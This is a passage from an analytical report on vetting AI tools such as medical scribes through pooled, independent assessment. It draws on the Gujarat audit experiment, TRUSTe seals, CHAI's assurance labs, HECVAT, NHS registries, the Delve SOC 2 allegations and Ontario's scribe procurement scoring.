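The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of these plants, so the team could compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

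Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust from boilers), but repeat readings showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. The auditors reported 73% of their readings as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new terms cut these false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing figure when the pool was paying, so better auditors do not explain the change.

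The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants on the new terms was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group influence the estimate, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The team put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, its benefits at $7,300.

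Duflo and colleagues changed all the parts of the system at once, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with a flat fee and spot checks. If the fee is too low to cover the sampling, even a randomly assigned auditor will skip it. The existing three-year limit on auditing the same plant had not stopped the false reports.

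### How far it carries over to AI

An AI vendor that hires its own assessor is in the same position as a Gujarat factory that hired its own pollution auditor. Rechecking the assessor's work, as the Gujarat reform did, would be easier with AI tools. Pollution changes between visits, but a second team can run the same version of a tool on the same held-back cases and should get nearly the same result. However, an assessment of an AI scribe also covers things that have no repeatable score, such as whether doctors find its mistakes easy to spot. A bonus for accuracy would reward assessors for the measurable part and might draw effort away from the rest.

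The legal compulsion behind Gujarat's audits is harder to reproduce. Factories there had to submit an audit or face closure, and even so roughly 30% of the plants in the study did not submit one in a given year. A vendor who dislikes its assigned assessor can usually walk away. Buyers can stop that only by refusing to buy unassessed tools, which takes a large group with some discipline. The worst factories cut their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity, and vendors will likewise fix their tools only if a bad verdict loses them sales.

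Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, while a buyers' group may have two assessors and ten tools. Spot-checking a fifth of ten verdicts means repeating two. If an assessor has wrongly passed three of the ten, two random repeats have a 53% chance of including at least one of those errors, and four have an 83% chance. Small schemes therefore need to check a larger share than Gujarat did. They should also change the checkers from time to time, since the experiment lasted only two years and the researchers warn that checkers and auditors might collude in the longer run.

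### Why doubtful vendors want a seal most

An honest assessor can still end up with a bad list. In a 2009 paper, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman studied the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. The best-known seal was TRUSTe's, which certified sites' privacy practices. Edelman looked up more than 500,000 popular websites in SiteAdvisor, a service that rated how safe sites were. His summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, reports that 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. The gap remained when he allowed for a site's popularity and, roughly, its type. BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better.

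The mechanism is *adverse selection*, in which the people who accept an offer are worse risks than average and whoever makes it cannot tell the good risks from the bad. A vendor with something to hide gains much more from a seal than one that every hospital already trusts, so such vendors will fill the list if the check is easy to pass.

Suppose 80 of 100 vendors are sound and 20 are not, and that a fifth of the sound vendors apply for a seal but four fifths of the unsound ones do. The assessor then receives applications from 16 sound vendors and 16 unsound ones. If it approves them all, half the vendors on its list are unsound, compared with 6% of those not on it, so a buyer would do better to choose a vendor without the seal. For the list to be as good as a random pick from the whole market, the assessor has to reject 12 of the 16 unsound applicants without rejecting any sound ones.

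TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that it turned down 12% of applicants on average and that every site it certified had to change something first. Neither figure settles whether Edelman was right. In the example, an assessor that correctly refused 12% of its 32 applicants would still have a list that was 43% unsound.

The study has weaknesses. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and TRUSTe's standards covered the use of personal information, so a site could meet them and still be unsafe in other ways. The study also does not measure how many unsound AI vendors apply for seals. But a buyers' group can avoid the problem of vendor self-selection by having its assessor examine every tool members are considering, instead of waiting for vendors to apply.

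### The health AI assurance laboratories

CHAI's attempt to set up testing laboratories ran into most of these difficulties. Three members of CHAI's board helped write the 2023 proposal in JAMA. Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists the alternatives the proposal considered, including local, government-run and commercial laboratories. John Halamka of the Mayo Clinic, who helped write the proposal, and Paul Cerrato wrote in Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* that small hospitals could not afford their own laboratories and that commercial ones run by large AI developers would be ethically doubtful.

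In 2024 CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, expected about 30 laboratories within the year and said that CHAI would make report cards public, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. He told Axios that the laboratories should have no "commercial entanglements" with the vendors whose models they validated.

CHAI's rules gave vendors a good deal of control. The *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook* (Hill, 2025) required testing organisations seeking certification to disclose conflicts of interest, refuse pay tied to a model's results and use CHAI's testing methods in any validation report. But the model's developer approved the parameters of the performance report, and publication was optional. CHAI would not see the results unless the customer agreed in writing, which would have made it hard to spot-check a provider's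 work as the Gujarat team did. A provider that broke the conflict rules would get a written warning for the first offence, lose its listing for three months for the second, and have to wait a year to reapply after the third.

BeeKeeperAI received the first certificate in May 2025. Its software lets a developer run a model on a hospital's records while the records stay with the hospital, and CHAI notes that BeeKeeperAI never takes possession of the model or the data. Two medical schools, Mount Sinai's in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta, supplied records of patients with heart failure. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that the developer pays and decides whether to publish the results. Mount Sinai has also invested in BeeKeeperAI. CHAI's rules allowed this tie but required its disclosure.

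The service tests a model on the two schools' data but does not validate it at the buyer's site. The buyer can do that itself, but it needs to see the central result to know what to expect. If ten vendors take the test and only the four with good results publish them, a clinic cannot tell the six that failed from vendors who never took the test.

No models were being tested when the service opened, and none were in the pipeline. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, said that another validation "could create waves" for a company already starting to sell its product. Vendors are in no hurry to take a hard test unless customers insist, whereas TRUSTe had the opposite problem of an easy test that attracted unsound vendors.

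### The dispute over who would set the rules

Critics attacked the laboratories long before the first one opened. Reader (2024) reported that start-ups and their investors, who had no part in the planning, feared the laboratories would unfairly benefit the organisations running them. The venture capital firm a16z argued that CHAI members such as Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic would gain control over which products reached the market, and Republican members of Congress raised similar concerns with the FDA in June 2024. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups to join in order to compete, according to *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* in Becker's Hospital Review.

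Some of these critics had interests of their own. A16z invests in companies that would have faced the tests, and the administration also objected to CHAI's ties to the previous administration. But the worry was reasonable. Duke, Mayo and Stanford helped found CHAI, and a source told Fierce Healthcare that they were among the most prolific developers of health algorithms. In slides from January 2026, CHAI reports that 75% of its members call themselves "industry" and that 24% of those, or about 18% of all members, are start-ups.

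CHAI replied that its work was voluntary, that it had no wish to be a regulator or gatekeeper, and that Google and Microsoft would not be validating smaller competitors' products. Anderson pointed out that its 3,000 members included start-ups and smaller healthcare providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025). Being voluntary is a good answer to the charge of acting as a regulator, but a weaker answer to O'Neill's other point, because a list that most hospitals consult can shut a vendor out even if it has no legal force. CHAI's laboratories never became important enough to show whether this would happen.

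By then CHAI had given up the idea. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare in 2026 that the laboratories had been a misstep, because doctors and nurses turned out to care more about monitoring tools in use than about testing them before purchase. He recalled a conversation with one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. A two-doctor practice choosing its first AI scribe has a different problem, and the laboratories might have helped with it.

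CHAI's founding health systems pledged it $1.25 million, and some start-ups share revenue with it instead of paying a membership fee, on terms that neither side has disclosed. Microsoft and Amazon left after the administration attacked CHAI. In February 2026 Signal1, a provider like BeeKeeperAI, said that CHAI had asked such companies to stop calling themselves certified. A looser "Partner Program" has replaced the certificates. CHAI's *Building Trust, Together* (2026) describes a core staff of fewer than ten and plans for governance playbooks, testing frameworks and a public registry, but no laboratories.

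Others have taken up parts of the original idea. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory for cardiovascular models. URAC, a healthcare accreditor, now accredits both developers and users of AI and named its first three in August (URAC, 2026). Anderson argues that the biggest obstacle for health AI is proof that the tools work, which the laboratories were supposed to supply. *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) reports his interest in the test programmes that US states are setting up.

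### Terms for the assessor's mandate

A buyers' group can put most of these lessons into its contract with the assessor, whichever kind it chooses.

- **Payment.** The group pays a flat fee, fixed in advance and high enough to cover the testing. Vendors may contribute through a levy on sales, but they do not choose the assessor, negotiate its fee or buy other services from it.
- **Rotation.** The group assigns each tool to an assessor, by lot if it has more than one, and moves the tool to another after two or three years. Yearly changes would waste the time an assessor spends learning a complicated product.
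- **Spot checks.** A second team repeats at least a fifth of the tests without warning and on the same version of the tool, or up to two fifths if the scheme covers only about ten tools. Part of the assessor's fee depends on how well the results agree.
- **Publication of refusals.** Vendors agree before testing starts that the group will publish every result, including refusals and withdrawals, with the version and date. The group also publishes how many tools the assessor examined, so that buyers can see how hard its approval is to get.

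## Collecting evidence through questionnaires, registries and certificates

An assessor with sound finances and no ties to vendors still has to decide what evidence to accept. It can draw on four kinds, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example for an AI scribe | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-attestation | The vendor ticks "yes" beside a question about deleting recordings after 30 days | What the vendor will put its name to | Whether the answer is true |
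| Documents | A deletion policy, a list of subcontractors | What the vendor's staff are supposed to do | Whether they do it |
| Third-party audit report | An accountant's report on the vendor's security | That an outsider tested certain safeguards over certain months | Everything outside its scope, usually including the quality of the notes |
| The assessor's own test | Drafted notes compared with 1,000 recorded consultations | How often this version errs on these cases | Where the recordings go, and how the next version will perform |

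The evidence is ordered by how hard it is for a vendor to produce when the claim behind it is false. Suppose 100 vendors sell AI scribes and 20 of them fail to delete recordings on time. When an assessor asks whether they delete on time, all 80 compliant vendors answer "yes", but so do 16 of the others. Of the 96 who said yes, 17% don't delete on time, barely below the original 20%. The assessor then asks each of the 96 for last month's deletion log. If 76 of the compliant vendors can send one and only 2 of the 16 others can, the share of non-compliant vendors among those who pass falls to under 3%.

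Stronger evidence is useful only if it addresses the question being asked. A contract and a list of subcontractors are better evidence of who can listen to an AI scribe's recordings than a test of the scribe on 1,000 consultations. An audit of the vendor's passwords and backups will not show whether the scribe invents symptoms.

### A questionnaire that colleges share

American colleges have had a common questionnaire for vendors since 2016, EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* (HECVAT). It covers cybersecurity, privacy, accessibility and compliance. EDUCAUSE, an association for people who run technology in higher education, gives it to colleges for free. Volunteers from colleges and vendors write the questions and set the scoring.

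The fourth version of the HECVAT came out in February 2025 and added questions on AI. The current release has 321 questions in seven sections, according to *What Is the HECVAT?* by SaltyCloud, a company that sells risk-management software. SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* puts the number on AI at 32, about a tenth of the total. They include separate parts for machine learning, such as software that predicts which students will drop out, and for large language models, which write text.

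A vendor gets the AI questions only if its answers on the opening sheet call for them, so the maker of a parking system without AI can skip them. But if a vendor completes the file in spring and adds a chatbot in autumn, the file will contain no AI answers, and a reader could conclude that the product has no AI.

Short answers about AI can be true but misleading. For example, a buyer may ask the vendor of an AI medical scribe whether it trains AI on customers' data. The vendor may truthfully answer "no" even if the company whose model it rents does train on that data. The answer may also cover the recordings but not the corrections that doctors make to the drafts, which are the most useful material for training. A buyer learns more by asking which companies receive the text and which contract clause stops each of them from training on it.

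In the HECVAT, the vendor answers questions on one part of a workbook and the college scores the answers on another. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Higher Education* explains that an asterisk marks the critical questions, which carry the most weight. A college with little time can review only those questions and get a list of them with a score. Reviewers can also change a question's standard weight or override the standard judgement of whether an answer complies. Kelly, in *Educause HECVAT Vendor Assessment Tool Gets an Upgrade*, adds that colleges can choose which categories count and mark some items as "non-negotiable".

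The non-negotiable items matter because a weighted total can hide a serious failure. In an invented example, a questionnaire has 60 critical questions worth 4 points each and 240 others worth 1 point each, for a total of 480. A vendor that gives the wrong answer only to the critical question on training AI with students' essays still scores 476, or 99%.

Two colleges can weight the same answers differently, so a score applies only to the college that calculated it, but the answers can be reused. Wolfia notes in its guide for vendors that the completed file describes the product rather than any particular campus, so the vendor can send it to every customer unchanged.

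### Who reads the answers

Colleges used to look up completed questionnaires in a shared index, which EDUCAUSE closed on 31 July 2025 because many of its files were out of date. EDUCAUSE is looking for another way to connect colleges with vendors, but for now each college asks the vendor for its file. Some vendors set conditions for access. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps its HECVAT in a customer portal behind a nondisclosure agreement, which may make it harder for colleges to discuss it with each other.

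Colleges share the questions, but each college has to read the answers itself. At one minute per question, reading 321 answers takes more than five hours. A small college with no security specialist will more likely read only the answers to the starred questions, or file the workbook without reading it.

AI can help institutions review vendors' questionnaire answers. EDUCAUSE's *Coming in January* (2024) described an internal trial in which generative AI compared one vendor's answers from different years to find what had changed. By August 2026, the association was teaching the use of AI for such reviews. *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026), its announcement of a webinar with risk staff from California State University and Duke, said the session would show how AI can summarise answers, find gaps and draft follow-up questions. The announcement also acknowledged that some professionals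 question AI's reliability.

Vendors can also use AI to answer security questionnaires. Software that drafts answers from a company's policy documents is common, and one seller, Delve, has boasted that its AI automated 70% of a questionnaire. If AI drafts the vendor's answers from its policies and the college's AI checks them against the same policies, the answers will almost always match, but neither step examines what the vendor actually did. The college learns only that the vendor has a consistent set of documents, which could have come from a template.

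Three parts of diligence still work despite this. Colleges can compare answers across years, because a changed answer needs an explanation no matter who wrote it. A named person at the vendor can sign the answers, which makes the company answerable for them if that person has read them. And a request for evidence from outside the paperwork, such as a log or a live demonstration of deleting a record, forces someone to check. A college that uses AI to save four hours of reading should spend one of those hours on such requests.

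### Registries in England, Australia and New Zealand

One NHS England scheme collects vendors' evidence centrally and leaves buyers to judge it. In January 2026, NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) announced a "self-certified" registry of AI scribe suppliers, with standards on clinical safety, technology and data protection. The registry opened with 19 suppliers. By October, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* (2026) listed 30, with a notice that all assurance and decision-making "sits with your local NHS organisation, not NHS England".

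Suppliers on the registry have to submit evidence, which NHS organisations can read through a central procurement office. This makes the registry more useful than a list of promises, because a hospital can compare suppliers' files without contacting them. But each hospital has to make that comparison itself, whereas under the NHS's innovator passport, one NHS body's assessment is meant to serve others.

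Some people thought the registry offered more assurance than this. The NHS Confederation, which represents health service organisations, welcomed it on the day of its launch. PharmiWeb's *Healthcare leaders welcome new national registry for AI note taking tools* (2026) quotes the Confederation's policy director, Layla McCay, as saying that leaders would have tools they "can be sure" comply with clinical safety and data standards. In the same sentence, she called the registry self-certified. A busy practice manager could understandably treat self-certification as assurance too.

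NHS England's announcement made the mistake easier to make. Under a headline about the NHS backing AI notetaking, it announced 19 suppliers and reported a study of one AI scribing tool at nine London sites. The study covered more than 17,000 patient encounters, in which clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients. This result provides little evidence of how well the other suppliers' products work, and the registry's criteria do not change that.

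The buyers' own checks became more important in July. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to health service leaders sent jointly with the medicines and devices regulator, said that some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices, but that scribes meant to support diagnosis or treatment are. Adding a feature can turn a scribe into a medical device, so the letter told boards to review any change in what the product does. It also told them to carry out their own due diligence and secure contract rights to audit the supplier, including when the AI model changes.

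A trust with a legal department can negotiate audit rights, but a two-doctor practice probably cannot, and would not know how to use them. The practice would benefit a good deal if NHS England published, next to each supplier's name, who last read the evidence and when, or stated that nobody had read it.

Safer Technologies for Schools, which serves schools in Australia and New Zealand, asks vendors a common set of questions on security, privacy and online safety, with extra ones for AI. The scheme's staff assess the answers for the school authorities. They can send back vague answers, which a registry that accepts vendors' answers unchecked will not do. However, the scheme still mostly examines what vendors supply. A maths tutoring tool with an excellent privacy record can still teach long division badly, and a teacher will find that out sooner than an assessor reading the vendor's answers.

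### What a security audit covers

Vendors most often send a *SOC 2 report* as outside proof. A licensed accountancy firm examines a company's safeguards for data, which auditors call controls, against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The criteria have five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

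Vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified", but a SOC 2 report is not a certification (podcast summary, Journal of Accountancy, 2026). In the report, the auditor gives an opinion, which may include reservations, and describes the tests behind it. Vendors can be certified to *ISO 27001*, an international standard for managing information security, but the certificate is shorter than a SOC 2 report and tells the buyer less. Neither document measures how well an AI tool does its job.

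Newer certificates for AI also have gaps. HITRUST, a body that certifies information security and is best known in American healthcare, has drafted up to 44 extra requirements for an AI security certificate. Applicants face only the requirements that fit their circumstances, and can earn the certificate without fully meeting all of them. Some allowance is reasonable, since few companies meet every requirement perfectly, but a buyer who sees only the logo cannot tell which requirements, if any, the company did not fully meet.

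### The Delve case

An audit report is reliable only if someone did the tests it describes. In March 2026 a scandal broke over whether the tests had been done for hundreds of these reports.

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits. It pitched AI as a way to cut months of work to days. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Delve reached a valuation of $300 million. Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers on its own page.

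In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous accuser who describes working for one of the company's customers, alleged that the company wrote auditors' conclusions for them, that accountancy firms approved these without real checks, and that customers received ready-made evidence of events that never took place, including board meetings. Much of the material came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' reports. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS, reports the allegation that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports shared nearly identical wording and that all 259 Type II reports had the same auditor's conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word.

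Delve denied this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, arguing that independent, licensed auditors issue the reports, that customers may choose their own auditor, and that similar wording is normal because most companies adopt the same standard controls. It described the board minutes as templates for customers to edit. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Karun Kaushik blamed a cyberattack by someone who had bought the product under false pretences. He also apologised for falling short of the company's standards, offered customers free repeat audits, and said Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and halting automation that touched audits. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory.

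As Delve argues, similar wording is compatible with honest testing. Audit opinions follow a set form, and a shared typing error shows that the reports came from one template. The more damaging allegation is that conclusions were written before the periods they covered had ended. Delve itself says that customers edit a draft report before the auditors test the controls, though it maintains that the auditors then test independently.

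The repeated sentence stated that nobody had reported any security incidents, according to *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software. If each of 259 companies had a 2% chance of recording an incident during its audit period, the chance that none did would be about 0.5%. Young companies may be poor at noticing incidents, so this does not prove fabrication, but an auditor who saw 259 clean records in a row should have asked why.

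DeepDelver's account also reflects badly on customers. The author's company knew that its new policies were inaccurate but adopted them anyway because it lacked the time to rewrite them. It also closed deals with the help of a web page that listed safeguards the company did not have. The company should have been suspicious of the price too. Delve's offer fell from $15,000 to $6,000, and the lower price included a second certification and 200 hours of staged attacks on the company's systems. Even if the whole $6,000 went toward the attacks, it would pay only $30 an hour for them and leave nothing for an auditor.

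No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the allegations. Delve is a defendant in litigation over a data breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor had confirmed the breach. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, open-source software from a company whose security certification Delve had handled. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* describes one of the class actions, filed in April. The claims in these lawsuits are also only allegations, and even if the certification proves to have been worthless, the plaintiffs would have to show that a proper audit would have prevented the attack.

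The AICPA told its peer reviewers in May 2026 that audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures do not meet professional standards, according to an AICPA official in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The article does not mention Delve, but the guidance is relevant to Delve's defence because companies can share a list of controls and still need different tests. The AICPA has also proposed tougher standards for SOC 2 audits. These were not final in late August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026).

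The AICPA advises reviewers to compare about five audit files from the same firm, because a single file is often not enough to reveal the problem. This advice is also useful to assessors. A clinic that buys one scribe sees one report, which may look fine. An assessor that covers 30 scribes may hold several reports from one audit firm, and ordinary document-comparison software will find the shared passages in minutes. Pooling can therefore catch an error that separate buyers would almost certainly miss, but only if the assessor keeps the reports and reads them. Ontario's scribe scheme had a more basic problem, as some audit reports were missing.

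### Five cheap checks

A buyer or assessor can spot a lot of weak evidence without security training. The first four checks use the audit report, which vendors will normally send under a confidentiality agreement.

1. Look at the dates. A Type II report covers a past period, often six or twelve months. If the period ended more than a year ago, ask for the next report. Then ask when the vendor last changed its AI model or added an AI feature, because a report cannot cover a product that did not exist at the time.

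2. Read the scope. The report should name the company that signs the contract and the product on offer, and should include confidentiality and privacy if the tool will handle patients' or pupils' data. Check which outside suppliers it leaves out. Many AI vendors rent their model from a larger company, and a report can exclude that company's controls entirely. With ISO 27001, ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls that the certificate covers.

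3. Find the exceptions. These are the tests in which a control failed, with the vendor's reply. A few minor ones are reassuring, since they suggest that somebody looked. Most reports also list things that the customer has to do, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave, and the buyer should copy these into its own to-do list.

4. Look up the auditor. The AICPA has a public search page for its peer reviews, in which one accountancy firm inspects another's work. Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, checked 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits. Of these, 193 had published a clean pass, 31 had kept their result private, 9 had never had a review and 4 had failed. The study comes from Secureframe, a competitor of Delve, but anyone can repeat the search. A private result is neither a pass nor a fail, so ask the firm for it. Even a pass is only moderately good evidence, given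 the AICPA's own warning about reviews that looked at a single SOC 2 file.

5. Ask for one document at random. Pick a control from the report by rolling a die or using a random-number generator, and ask the vendor for the evidence behind it within two working days. Choose something that the work itself would have produced, like a deletion log, a record of who lost access last month or the ticket for a software fix. A policy is a poor choice, since anyone can write one overnight.

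The fifth check is the strongest, though a single request will often miss a gap. If a vendor has no real evidence for 10% of its controls, one random request has a 10% chance of finding a gap. Ten requests would find at least one 65% of the time. IANS recommends that companies check five to ten of their own controls this way.

Buyers are more likely to find gaps if they pool their requests. If 20 practices each ask the same vendor for one document, choosing independently, and send the replies to the assessor, the chance of finding at least one gap is 88%, and no practice spends more than a few minutes. The vendor cannot prepare for the requests because the buyers choose them by rolling a die. The assessor should publish how many requests each vendor received, how many it answered in time and what it failed to produce.

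## Testing the tools and scoring the vendors

An assessor's own test is better evidence than anything a vendor sends in, if the test is large enough and a bad result can keep a vendor off the list. When Ontario drew up its prequalified list of AI scribes, it tested each product on two recordings and counted the result for 4% of the total score. Auditor General Shelley Spence published these details in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), after her office reviewed the bids and the evaluators' comments.

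### How Ontario built its list

Ontario's Ministry of Health started the scribe programme and paid part of its cost. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran the competition in consultation with the ministry, the agency Ontario Health, and OntarioMD, a subsidiary of the province's medical association. Doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists may buy from the list or elsewhere.

The competition had two stages. In the first, vendors attested that their own products met requirements such as security controls and comprehensive notes. Those that did so moved on to the second stage, where evaluators scored them. A vendor needed 371 of 530 points to make the list, and 20 did.

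The accuracy test was part of the second stage. Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran them through their scribes offline, with no evaluator present, and sent back the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Clinicians from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. Their comments describe errors in the notes of all 20 approved vendors:

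- Nine scribes invented content, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Some notes said "no masses found" when the recording contained nothing of the kind, which could lead the next doctor to believe that somebody had examined the patient.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six of these did so in both.

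The documentation was also incomplete. Vendors could submit security documents or a timeline for supplying them later. Eleven of the 20 supplied no outside audit report or security certificate, and five supplied no assessment of security threats or privacy risks, though all 20 declared that they kept the necessary documents. When a vendor sent a SOC 2 report, evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and whether it noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered the risks of AI. They took the vendors' word that patient data stayed in Canada. Vendors described their procedures for addressing bias but did not have to supply test results, so the evaluators had no evidence of how well each scribe understood people with different accents.

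Supply Ontario gave buyers a more reassuring account. On the list's web page, *Tender-20123*, it tells them that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification". In February 2026 it promoted the list in *Ontario AI Scribe Program* (2026) as a way to get a "safe, secure, and vetted tool". Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes and research health technology, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that the reliance on vendors' own statements is a more serious finding than the hallucinations. A later finding supports them. Vescera (2026), in *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website*, found that one approved vendor's site carried testimonials from doctors who appear not to exist. This proves nothing about the quality of the vendor's notes, but it is a poor sign in a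 scheme that relies on what vendors say about themselves.

### Why a vendor could fail on accuracy and still pass

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors | Share earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 86% |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 | 69% |
| System security controls | 63 | 45 | 71% |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 | 89% |
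| Clinical format (templates, several speakers) | 47 | 43 | 91% |
| Business (interface, training, price) | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Outside audit report (SOC 2 Type II) | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Threat and privacy risk assessments | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Total | 530 | 405 | 76% |

The approved vendors did worst on the last four criteria, where they earned 47% of the points (28 of 60), compared with 80% on everything else. Signing the standard contract without changes earned a vendor more than twice as many points as writing two perfect notes.

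This is *compensatory scoring*, in which a high mark on one criterion makes up for a low mark on another. A vendor could lose 530 − 371 = 159 points and still pass. No criterion is worth more than 159, so a vendor could score zero on any one of them and still get onto the list if its other marks were high enough. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that a vendor could score zero on security controls, accuracy and bias together. Those criteria are worth 63 + 20 + 10 = 93 points, so the vendor could still score up to 437. If it also scored zero on the audit report and the risk assessments, it could still reach 407, which is 36 above the pass mark.

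Domestic presence was worth 159 points, so a vendor with no links to Ontario needed a perfect score on everything else. The average approved vendor would still have passed with 393 points if it had scored zero for its notes, but without its points for domestic presence it would have failed with 269. A province may have good reasons to favour local companies, but a doctor choosing from the list would probably assume that the score was mostly about the scribe.

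The alternative is a *minimum threshold* on each critical criterion, so that a vendor passes only if its total reaches the pass mark and its marks for accuracy, security and bias each reach a minimum. Suppose an Ontario company gets full marks for domestic presence, 200 of the 248 points for privacy, contract, format and business, 30 of the 93 points for all the security items, and 2 points each for accuracy and bias. Its total of 393 gets it onto Ontario's list. A minimum of 60% on each of the three critical criteria would keep it off.

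A threshold would not help a good vendor that the weights shut out. Suppose a rival earns 19 points for accuracy, 9 for bias, 85 for security and 215 of the 248, but only 40 for domestic presence. It clears every threshold but still fails, with 368 points. Only a change in the weights or the pass mark would let it in. Changing the weights would have kept out the first company only if the change was drastic. For a zero on accuracy to rule a vendor out, accuracy would have to be worth more than 30% of the marks, and there is no room to give security and bias that much weight as well.

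The Auditor General of Ontario recommended both changes. Supply Ontario agreed to set thresholds but refused to raise the weights, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together gave these matters enough weight. The argument is partly right, because the mandatory stage did work as a threshold, but vendors passed that stage by stating that they met its criteria.

Every approved scribe made some kind of error, so a threshold of zero errors would have left none on the list. With such a small test, luck would also have decided many of the results.

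### How many consultations a test needs

If a scribe makes a certain error in a share *p* of consultations, the chance that none of *n* independent test recordings reveals it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error that occurs in 10% of consultations, that chance is 81% with two recordings (0.9 × 0.9) and about 4% with thirty.

| Test recordings | Chance of missing an error that occurs in 10% of consultations | Chance of missing one that occurs in 2% | Highest plausible error rate after a clean test |
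| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 81% | 96% | 78% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 26% |
| 30 | 4% | 55% | 10% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 13% | 3% |
| 300 | Practically zero | 0.2% | 1% |

Buyers often misjudge how much a test with no errors proves. The last column gives the error rate, *p*, at which a test of *n* notes would have only a 5% chance of showing no errors, so (1 − *p*) to the power of *n* equals 0.05. Taking logarithms, *n* × ln(1 − *p*) is about −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*. After 30 clean notes, the true rate may still be about 10%. The approximation fails for very small tests (3/2 would be 150%). The exact figure for two recordings is 78%, so a vendor that produced two perfect notes for Ontario would have proved very little.

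Two bad notes are stronger evidence of a problem than one. Ontario's test was good enough to reveal problems with the AI scribes because the problems were so common. Eleven vendors left out mental health details in one note and six did so in both, so 23 of the 40 notes were bad. With a single recording, the evaluators would have caught 11 or 12 vendors on average. The second recording raised the number to 17.

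Twelve of the 20 scribes got the drug wrong here, but that doesn't establish a general error rate of 60%. All the vendors worked from the same two recordings, and one mumbled drug name could account for all twelve errors. A test needs more consultations, and more varied ones. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a study of six products for Canadian primary care, rated the notes good to excellent but found persistent omissions. Small talk, extra speakers and complicated conditions all affected accuracy, so a test made up of tidy conversations between one doctor and one patient would overstate how accurate the products are.

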